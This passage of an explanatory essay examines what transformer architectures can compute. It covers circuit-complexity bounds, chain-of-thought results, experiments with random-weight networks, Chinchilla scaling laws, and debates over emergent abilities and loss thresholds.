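The sender does not know which symbol the other person will need, so the message must carry all n of them. This product therefore has to grow in proportion to n with one layer, but only in proportion to log n with two. A one-layer network could still do the task for any given n if it were wide enough, so the bound concerns efficiency as much as possibility.

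Altabaa and colleagues prove a comparable result about attention itself. Their task is to look up one of 2ᵐ stored items by its key. One ordinary attention head can do this with a width of m + 2, or 22 for about a million items. If attention must weight all the earlier tokens equally, the necessary width grows almost in proportion to the number of items. Ordinary attention is so efficient here because the weight a token gives to other tokens can depend on what they contain.

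### Writing intermediate steps

Chain of thought raises the limit on what a model can compute without changing its weights. For example, a model tracking five objects as they swap places can write down their order after each swap. Each forward pass then needs only the last order and the next swap.

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how many intermediate tokens a model needs to solve various classes of problems. The results assume logarithmic precision, except in the last row of the table, where some proofs assume higher precision.

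| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Some power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything a computer can solve |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some power of n. It covers sorting, finding the shortest route between two places on a map, and most of what people consider practical computation. The results in the second and third rows assume a simplified form of attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. A proof published in 2026 shows that a model with ordinary attention can carry out any computation if it has unlimited steps.

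In these proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each step the transformer writes a token that records the state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer has no tape, so to find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

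Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues went further in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (2025), proving that there is a transformer with fixed size and weights that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt and can write as much as it needs. The prompt works like a program that a user loads onto a computer.

The proof rules out the general claim that transformers, as a family, cannot compute some function that other computers can. It does not imply that GPT-2 or any other trained model is like the transformer in the proof, whose weights were constructed by hand. Training may never produce similar weights. A prompt that solves a hard problem may also be as difficult to find as the solution, and a real model can hold only a limited amount of text.

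In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer could learn these methods from short chains of thought and still carry them out correctly on much longer ones. They proved that, under an idealised model of learning and with a fixed vocabulary, this guarantee extends only to problems in TC⁰. A chain of thought can express solutions to problems outside TC⁰, but a network that learned them from short examples may go wrong on long ones. One obstacle is finding the latest value written at a given place.

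Their remedy changes the text by giving each place on the tape its own "signpost" token, so the vocabulary grows with the size of the problem. The chain also records each change from an old value to a new one, rather than only the new value. The network can then work out the current value by counting the changes to and from each value, without having to find the latest change. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with this format, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer problems. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements did not generalise to longer chains, and the new format could improve this. The extra tokens enlarge the embedding table, but the plan of operations stays the same.

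### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Circuit classes are one of several ways to predict what transformers can do in a single forward pass. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven such theories on 19 tasks, and proved new results where a theory had no prediction yet. The tasks included majority, parity, binary addition, looking up an item by its position, matching brackets, and finding paths in graphs. Another was a chained version of the induction-head task, in which each lookup starts from the answer to the previous one.

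They compared the predictions with three sets of experiments.

- They trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 256 on each task at lengths from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples and five seeds, and tested it at the same length.
- They trained networks on lengths up to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding position.
- They gave five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of each task and three solved examples. They switched reasoning off and tested lengths up to 128.

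For most tasks, accuracy was rescaled so that a constant guess scored 0% and perfect answers scored 100%. A task counted as easy if the best run or model scored at least 90% at the longest length. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

| Theory | What it assumes about a transformer | Same length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
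| Star-free | Each head reads exactly one earlier token | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Constant-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | Constant-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier tokens of a given kind | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging limited messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
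| Sensitivity | Training struggles if most single-bit changes alter the answer | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The last row looks worse than it is, because Sensitivity makes predictions for only nine, six and seven of the tasks in the three columns. C-RASP did best overall but wrongly predicted that the basic induction-head task would be hard. Small transformers learned that task, and models with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and position encoding generalized to inputs of length 256.

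Under the TC⁰ bound, only two of the 19 tasks should be hard. Both involve finding paths in graphs, and both did prove hard. The other 17 counted as easy only in the sense that the bound did not rule them out. The small networks learned eight of these, and the pretrained models solved two of the 15 they were tested on. One would expect this of an upper bound, which may correctly exclude the tasks above it but gives little guidance about the many tasks below.

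Parity is the clearest example of a failure that can occur without such a ceiling. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and a network of this size could easily store the answer to each. The five networks were trained on 65,536 examples, in which each string appeared about 256 times on average, but they got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their training examples right, where guessing would give 50%. Three theories of expressivity had predicted that parity would be hard, but for a reason that does not apply at this length.

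Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin's 2024 sensitivity theory gives a better explanation. Parity is highly sensitive to its input, since changing any one bit always changes it. Hahn and Rofin showed that the weights for such a function occupy a small, isolated region among all possible settings, which training is unlikely to find. The experiment used only one training recipe, with 2,048 steps, so another might succeed.

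The small networks also could not learn to tell whether a particular connection was in a list when training marked only the final answer as right or wrong. The researchers then put the question before the list and also marked an answer after every connection. With these changes, the same design learned the task at every length except 128, where the best network scored 87%. The new input order may explain part of the improvement, but either way, weights suited to the task already existed for this design.

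Without reasoning, none of the five pretrained models reached the threshold on any of four tasks that the small four-layer networks learned: majority, looking up an item by its position, matching brackets of limited depth, and the basic induction-head task. The pretrained models could, however, find a connection in a list, which the small networks could not do when only the final answer was marked. The small networks had trained on one task at a time with thousands of examples, whereas the pretrained models were given three. The pretrained models' failures may therefore reflect their training, how software splits text into tokens, or the prompt, and do not show that larger transformers are incapable of these tasks.

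OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, solved most of the tasks up to length 128 when allowed a medium amount of reasoning. These included parity and the two graph tasks that every applicable theory had predicted to be hard in one pass. It still fell short on bracket matching, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions were all 1. The researchers attribute the bracket failures mainly to the unusual answer format, which required listing every symbol that could legally come next at each point. In binary addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers ran out of tokens, but GPT-5 would have fallen short even with these excluded. The overall results agree with the theory of chain of thought, in which intermediate tokens help most on problems that need many sequential steps.

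### A measured limit at 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that a model's architecture still limits what it can do even when it writes out its reasoning. In their main test, a model must turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. The researchers know the smallest number of swaps each puzzle needs, and a program checks whether the model's swaps produce the target arrangement.

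Twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, got worse as the puzzles needed more swaps. Their accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, a point the researchers call the deterministic horizon. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could use an exact solver. Asking for longer reasoning raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

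To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues suppose that the chance of a mistake rises with each step d, because the model's attention spreads over more and more text:

error at step d = ε₀ + γd/L

probability of no mistake in d steps ≤ exp(−ε₀d − γd²/2L)

For GPT-4o, the paper sets ε₀ to 0.02 and γ/L to 0.001, and the bound then falls to one half at about 22 steps. These values were fitted to the accuracy curve, so the match does not independently confirm the explanation. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error that the model requires. A decline in attention to the relevant tokens would have to explain the rest, but the paper does not measure it.

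The paper includes a mathematical limit on how much information one attention layer can read, but that limit is far too high to matter. For a network of roughly GPT-3's dimensions, it allows about 2^18,425 distinguishable states, while an arrangement of 16 items needs only about 2^44. Guo and colleagues state that total capacity is not the constraint, and they leave the link between their theorem and the growing error as an open problem.

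Their evidence for a ceiling is therefore experimental. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,000 correct solutions of the shortest possible length, and accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 points. The experiment used one small model and one training method, which they list as a limitation. Lake and Baroni's results showed how much changing the training method can matter, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence about an architecture.

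The horizon also increased with model size, from 20 steps for Llama's 8-billion-weight model to 28 for the 70-billion one, and from 19 to 28 between two sizes of Qwen. Guo and colleagues fit the horizon to the square root of the model's width, but they have only four data points, and a formula based on the total number of weights fits at least as well. If the horizon is a ceiling at all, it applies to a particular configuration rather than to all transformers. Even this is doubtful, because the small reasoning model o3-mini reached 31 steps and the larger o3 only 29. Guo and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's way of reasoning extends its horizon beyond what they would predict from its architecture.

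In a doctoral thesis also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the stronger claim that architecture alone sets a limit on accuracy, and that past a certain depth "no amount of training moves it". This is hard to reconcile with the results on chain of thought. At each step of the puzzle, a model has to copy the last arrangement and swap two neighbours, and there are weights that let a transformer of fixed depth do this exactly. A theorem ruling out such weights would need assumptions that do not hold for transformers in general.

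A simpler explanation is that small error rates add up over a long task, as in janus's calculation. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* fits its results on tasks of 5 to 50 steps by assuming a constant chance of success at each step, which gives a curve with no special threshold. If better training cut the error rate to a tenth of its current value, a model with the same architecture could complete tasks about ten times as long.

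GPT-5's results on parity are also evidence against a general limit at about 30 steps. One mistake in a parity task makes the answer wrong, yet GPT-5 with reasoning scored above 90% on strings of 128 bits. It may have taken fewer steps by counting the ones in groups instead of going through the string bit by bit, but a model that finds a shorter method has still solved the task. Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-5 on their puzzles.

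## What a transformer can do before it is trained

Proofs about an architecture cover every possible setting of the weights, including settings that training will never find. An untrained network tests more directly what the architecture supplies by itself, because its weights are random. But its embeddings are random too, so nothing connects the token "7" with the number seven, and a test of addition would mostly measure that missing connection. Researchers therefore train only the input and output layers and leave the rest of the network random.

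### Training only the embeddings and the output

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, used small GPT-2-style transformers with two layers and a width of 1,024. They froze the 25 million weights inside the layers at their random starting values and trained only three tables: the token embeddings, the position embeddings, and the output table that turns the final list of numbers into probabilities. They argue that if a network learns a task this way, the random layers must already carry out the computation, and training has only found a suitable code for the inputs and outputs.

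They tried four tasks:

- adding two numbers from 0 to 198 and giving the remainder after division by 199 (modular addition);
- reading up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then giving the value that belongs to one of the markers (needle in a haystack);
- adding two ten-digit numbers written with their digits in reverse order;
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

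For comparison, they trained all the weights of ordinary transformers and of an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The table shows the median accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
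| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The wide random transformer did all four tasks perfectly, while the LSTM reached only 53% accuracy on ten-digit addition, even though training could change all its weights. This is good evidence that the transformer design makes some computations easy to reach. Much of the advantage seems to come from attention. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain running sum over earlier tokens in a network of width 512, accuracy was 18% on the needle task and 26% on ten-digit addition.

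The random networks also used mechanisms similar to those in trained networks. On the needle task, each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the final marker attended to the matching value in the second, much as in an induction head. For modular addition, training arranged the number embeddings in circles, as it does in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas attribute these results to the networks' width. A wide random network mixes its inputs in many ways, and the embeddings can steer its activity into a few directions where the mixing happens to be useful. In modular addition, ten of 1,024 possible directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings. A network of width 16 offers far fewer combinations, which is presumably why it failed. An untrained transformer's capabilities therefore depend on its size as well as its plan of operations.

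Still, it is a stretch to say that these abilities were present before training. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a model already has an ability if very little training brings it out, but the training here was hardly very little. The three trained tables held between 90,000 and 627,000 weights, and they learned from 10 million examples on every task except modular addition. The random layers also add accurately only when training has found input embeddings that suit them. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output table and left the input embeddings random, accuracy fell to 0.4% on unseen modular sums, 18% on the needle task and 27% on ten-digit addition.

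The limits were clearer on harder tasks. In one, the network had to memorise a random number for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. A fully trained transformer of width 128 remembered 80.5% of the random numbers, while one with random layers remembered 4.5%. The network with random layers had fewer weights to train, but it also stored less in each trainable weight, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9.

Zhong and Andreas also trained networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The loss was 2.64 with random layers and 1.35 with full training, equivalent on average to choosing among about 14 and four equally likely tokens, respectively. The network with random layers wrote mostly grammatical sentences that did not form a coherent story, such as "Max fell down and hurt his knee. Max cried and came to him." It had a width of 512 and about 10 million trainable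 weights, but a fully trained network with a width of 32 and 0.7 million weights did about as well. Using four random layers instead of two made the loss slightly worse.

In their last test, Zhong and Andreas had random networks imitate the outputs of other small transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the target grew from 12 to 32, and they suggest that random transformers may be able to learn only computations that fit into a few dimensions. Language seems to need more than that. But Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that transformers with frozen random attention performed competitively as language models, so training the other parts can make up for a good deal of randomness.

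### Random layers against pretrained ones

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) compared six frozen layers from a pretrained language model with six frozen random layers. The pretrained layers came from Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 60 layers. The random layers had the same width (5,376) and the same number of heads per layer (32). Small trainable parts converted strings of bits into lists of numbers that the layers could process, and converted the results back.

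The tasks were copying a string of bits, adding binary numbers, and applying Rule 90, which sets each cell in a row to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The table shows the share of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Random network, first seed | Random network, second seed | Frozen Gemma layers (average) | Gemma runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 6 |
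| Binary addition | 0.380 | 0.379 | 0.209 | 3 |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 | 0.493 | 0.252 | 2 |

The difference was largest on Rule 90. At length 20, the edge of the training range, the Gemma layers got about 0.02% of the bits wrong, while the two random networks got 46% and 49% wrong. The random networks' training loss stayed at the level of guessing for all 50,000 steps. Bektursun concludes that architecture alone does not explain how well the Gemma layers did, and that their pretrained weights must contribute something.

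The evidence supports this, but the networks compared differ in architecture as well as weights. Gemma does not shrink its attention scores in the standard way, so with random weights each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Bektursun therefore considered a random copy of Gemma an unfair control and built the random network on the GPT-2 design instead. The comparison also included only two random networks.

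A simulated robot task with cubes gives a closer comparison, because one of its controls was a Gemma layer with random weights. A single pretrained layer, again with trainable parts around it, succeeded in 60% of attempts on average over three runs, and the random version in 0.9%. The pretrained runs varied widely, with two doing well and the third collapsing to zero. A random GPT-2-style layer never succeeded in its one run. On another robot task, a random Gemma layer reached 87% and a pretrained one 97%, so an untrained layer was nearly enough there.

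A transformer with only 6.4 million weights, which Bektursun trained from scratch on each task, beat the frozen Gemma layers on both copying and Rule 90. It got 7% of the bits wrong in copying and 16% in Rule 90 at length 30. The random networks therefore failed because of their weights, or because the trainable parts around them could not make those weights useful, and not because the transformer design is unsuited to these tasks.

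How capable an untrained transformer appears depends heavily on how much of the task the trained parts around it can do. Zhong and Andreas's random network added ten-digit numbers perfectly, while Bektursun's got 38% of the bits wrong, but the two setups differed. Zhong and Andreas trained a separate embedding for every token and position, and reversed the digits to make carrying easier. They tested on numbers of the same length as in training, while Bektursun tested on longer inputs than the network had trained on. Zhong and Andreas also used 10 million examples, against Bektursun's 1.6 million. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

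### Prompting a network of random numbers

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a transformer whose weights are all random can approximate a very wide range of functions without any training, given the right soft prompt. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers that enter the network in place of token embeddings and need not correspond to any words. The network in the proof has one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward sublayer.

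People sometimes describe results of this kind as covering any continuous function. This theorem is a little narrower. It covers functions that assign a number to each point of a smooth, bounded shape and do not change too abruptly between nearby points. Formally, there must be constants L and α, with α between 0 and 1, such that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · |x − z|^α

for all points x and z. The temperature at each point on a globe would be an example, and the proof would handle it as follows.

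1. Take temperature readings y₁, …, yₙ at n places x₁, …, xₙ.
2. Estimate the temperature at a new place x by averaging the readings, with more weight on nearby ones. Statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s:

   estimate = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,  wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

The number h determines how fast the weight falls with distance. Attention computes an average of the same form, with exponentials of scores as the weights and values in place of the readings. Each reading needs a prompt token whose score against x produces the weight wᵢ (apart from a factor that cancels out) and whose value comes out of the network as yᵢ. If x has d coordinates, finding this token means solving d + 2 linear equations. The token has as many adjustable numbers as the network is wide, and when the network's weights are random, the equations have a solution with probability 1. Raising the scores of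 all the prompt tokens by the same amount then reduces the attention from x to itself to almost zero.

The prompt therefore contains every temperature reading, encoded for this particular network. To approximate rainfall instead, one would replace these with rainfall readings and leave the network unchanged. The network computes a weighted average, and all the information about the function comes from whoever writes the prompt. That person must already know the function's values at many points, as well as the random weights, to solve the equations.

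Such a prompt can become very long. Up to logarithmic factors, the proof guarantees that the average squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2α/(2α+k)), where k is the number of dimensions of the shape. On the surface of a globe (k = 2) with α = 1, the guaranteed rate is n^(−1/2), so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many prompt tokens. In ten dimensions, it takes 64 times as many.

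Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a sphere, and their prompts matched the statistical estimate almost exactly. But gradient descent, the usual training method, found no useful prompt for the fully random network. They attribute this to numerical problems caused by very large attention scores. They also trained the weights of the same kind of network without a prompt. It could not fit the function at all, because attention has nothing to average when x is the only token.

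The theorem shows that even a transformer with random weights can do a task, if "can do" means only that some prompt would make it give the right outputs. Ability in this sense is no evidence of what a trained model has learned. Qiu and colleagues' universal transformer also takes its program from the prompt, but its designers gave it weights that can execute the program. Hsu and Lai's network is closer to Harding and Sharadin's model that outputs 57 when prompted to, except that it can also interpolate between the answers it receives. A claim that an architecture can do a task is informative only if it includes how much of the solution the prompt contains.

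### How far training moves a network from its start

Some common measurements of a network's internal activity barely distinguish trained models from untrained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models of various sizes and to versions with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into features, which software then tries to describe in words. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that training produced a feature, unless researchers run the same test on a random network for comparison.

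Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, used a measurement that does show a large change. They wanted to predict, with little computation, which pairs of models would combine well. They gave two networks the same set of images or texts and, for each item, listed the ten other items that each network represented most similarly to it. The overlap is the average share of items that the two lists have in common, from 0 to 1.

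| Networks compared | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Two random starts of the same architecture | 0.83 on average | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Random starts from different model families | about 0.54 | about 0.35 |
| A pretrained model and a random version of it | 0.19 on average | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Before training, two vision networks of the same design mostly agree about which images are alike, probably because random layers tend to keep images with similar pixels close together. Pretraining replaces most of each image's nearest neighbours. In language models, a pretrained network has about as much in common with its untrained version as two untrained networks from different families have with each other. Some of the original structure may survive, since two unrelated lists of ten neighbours from a set of 1,024 items would share only about 1% of their entries.

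The architecture's influence also seems to persist after training. Pairs of model families that overlapped more at random initialization tended to overlap more after pretraining, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of language families. However, families with similar designs may also have similar training data and methods, which would make them more alike whatever their architecture. The overlap also concerns which inputs a network treats as similar, and two networks that match on this may still differ in the tasks they can do.

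## Experiments that change only the size

If a developer changes a network's number of layers and width but keeps the same basic architecture, training text and training method, any new ability should come from size. These experiments test whether models in one family have to share the same limits. As networks grow, their loss falls smoothly, often by a predictable amount, but their scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply.

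### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at the company DeepMind. The networks had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. A short formula fitted the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer could often have continued a text in several ways. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of text. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28 from its results.

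DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher. It then used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights but learned from almost five times as much text. Putting their sizes into the formula gives these losses:

| Model | Weights | Tokens | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
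| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

A loss of 1.94 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Chinchilla also did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, scoring about 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. Gopher, the larger model, did worse because it was trained on too little text for its size.

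Suppose a developer made Chinchilla ten times larger and trained it on the same text. The size term would fall from 0.083 to 0.038, but further growth in size alone could not bring the loss below 1.85, the sum of E and the data term. This limit comes from the amount of text, not from the architecture.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fit it poorly. Their own estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. For Chinchilla, these values halve the loss that more text could remove, from 0.16 to 0.08, and raise the floor, E, by 0.13.

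The correction matters for estimating what a network of a given size can never do. Under the formula, a network with N weights cannot get its loss below E + A/N^a, even with unlimited text. To reach a loss of 2.0, it would need at least 1.5 billion weights with the original constants and about 7 billion with the corrected ones. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. If such a limit exists, it applies to a configuration, and a developer can get past it by adding weights without changing the plan of operations.

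### Six layers or forty-eight

An older study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found that a network's loss depended strongly on its total number of weights and very little on how they were divided between depth and width. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of GPT-2 XL. By the formula 12*Ld*², where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the width, the two have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion weights.

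This result comes from early research, and Chinchilla's success later overturned the same paper's advice to spend most of any extra computing power on larger networks rather than on more text. A similar loss also doesn't guarantee similar abilities. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) found that a transformer's shape, and not only its size, affected how well it did on tasks after further training, and it favoured deeper and narrower networks. The proofs about depth also favour deeper networks, but the tasks that need many layers may be too rare in ordinary text to affect the average loss.

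### Abilities that appear at one size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, meaning that one could not have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so comparing them comes close to changing size alone. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model got 80.2% of three-digit addition problems right. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10% right, and the smaller ones were near zero. Someone who had tested only the seven smaller models could reasonably have concluded that the GPT-3 design was unsuited to arithmetic.

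In the Word in Context task, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the architecture might be to blame, since GPT-3 reads only from left to right and the task involves looking back and comparing two passages. Chinchilla did no better than chance either. But Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google transformer with 540 billion weights that also reads from left to right, scored above chance. This doesn't prove that size was the cause, because PaLM also differed from GPT-3 in its training text and some details of its design. But since a left-to-right transformer can beat chance on the task, the architectural explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

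### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each step right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Complete answers correct |
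|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

As accuracy per step goes from 50% to 70%, a small test would hardly register any change in the right-hand column. Between 80% and 95%, the score rises by almost 50 points. The underlying skill improves steadily throughout. janus's calculation for 100-token tasks works the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted only completely correct sums, accuracy jumped as size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. Larger sets of test questions also showed that the small models were sometimes right, although they would have scored zero on a short test. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the cases that other researchers had labelled emergent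 involved one of two metrics that give no partial credit. The team also deliberately made image-processing networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

The metric explains the shape of the curve, but the models still differ in what they can do. Someone who wants a sum needs every digit to be right, and GPT-3 usually gets them all right while the model with 13 billion weights usually does not. In that sense the two may differ fundamentally, but the steady improvement in partial scores gives no reason to think that they use different algorithms. Measuring partial credit may also help researchers predict an ability before it appears. The GPT-4 technical report (OpenAI, 2023) used a similar measure, the average logarithm of pass rates on a set of programming problems, to predict the model's result from models trained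 with at most a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

Real errors are not independent, however. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. Larger models completed many more steps, even when small models were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Greater size alone did not fix this, but letting models reason before each answer reduced it. Scores on short tasks may therefore miss differences between sizes that appear on long tasks, and a calculation that assumes constant accuracy per step gives only a first estimate of those differences.

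### Thresholds in the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the metric could account for the reported cases of emergence, not that emergence is impossible. Some jumps remain when researchers change the metric.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model repeatedly during training and compared its scores with its loss at the time. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could match a larger one trained on less.

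On MMLU, a similar Chinese test and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the right choice instead of counting correct answers. That measure gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the result. Still, a multiple-choice test also requires a model to connect each answer with its letter, and part of the threshold may reflect that skill rather than knowledge of the subject. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens.

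Average loss can fall smoothly as models grow even if one ability appears abruptly at a certain size. Suppose that a skill affects one token in 10,000, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss then falls by only 0.0005, too little to notice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the whole loss curve might consist of such steps. They made artificial data with many separate subtasks, some far more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, starting with the common ones, yet the average loss followed a smooth power law. Natural language may not divide into separate skills so neatly, but the experiment shows that a smooth average loss does not imply that every ability improves smoothly.

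This also weakens nostalgebraist's argument that training spreads improvement evenly across skills. A rare skill contributes little to the average loss, even if the model is very bad at it, so the model may learn it only after more common ones.

Later research suggests that prediction is harder than either side of the dispute had claimed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how scores change with scale and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different validation text, could completely change the trend. Some apparent jumps may also reflect variation between random seeds, since two networks of the same size can score on different sides of a jump. Predictions about larger models therefore fail often enough that low scores from several small models are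 weak evidence of what the model family can do.

### What one number covers

Until late 2026, the public evidence came mostly from older models and small experiments. That November, OpenAI released the losses of its base models, which have had only pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, calls the loss log-perplexity and measures it on company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Code is easier to predict than most writing, so these values are not comparable with Chinchilla's.

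GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and groundbreaking results began. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

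The differences look small because the loss is an average over single tokens, but they add up over a longer passage. If the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability a model assigns to a 100-token passage typically grows by a factor of e¹⁵, or about three million. A modest change in the average can therefore go with a large change in longer pieces of work, though this does not explain why mathematics in particular should improve.

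The figures are consistent with Du and colleagues' idea of thresholds but do not test it. As the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss and mathematical ability could improve together because everything about the models improves over time. Separating the two would require varying the loss while holding post-training fixed, which the published figures do not allow.

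They do allow a comparison that counts against using loss alone. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's models compare as follows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
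| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

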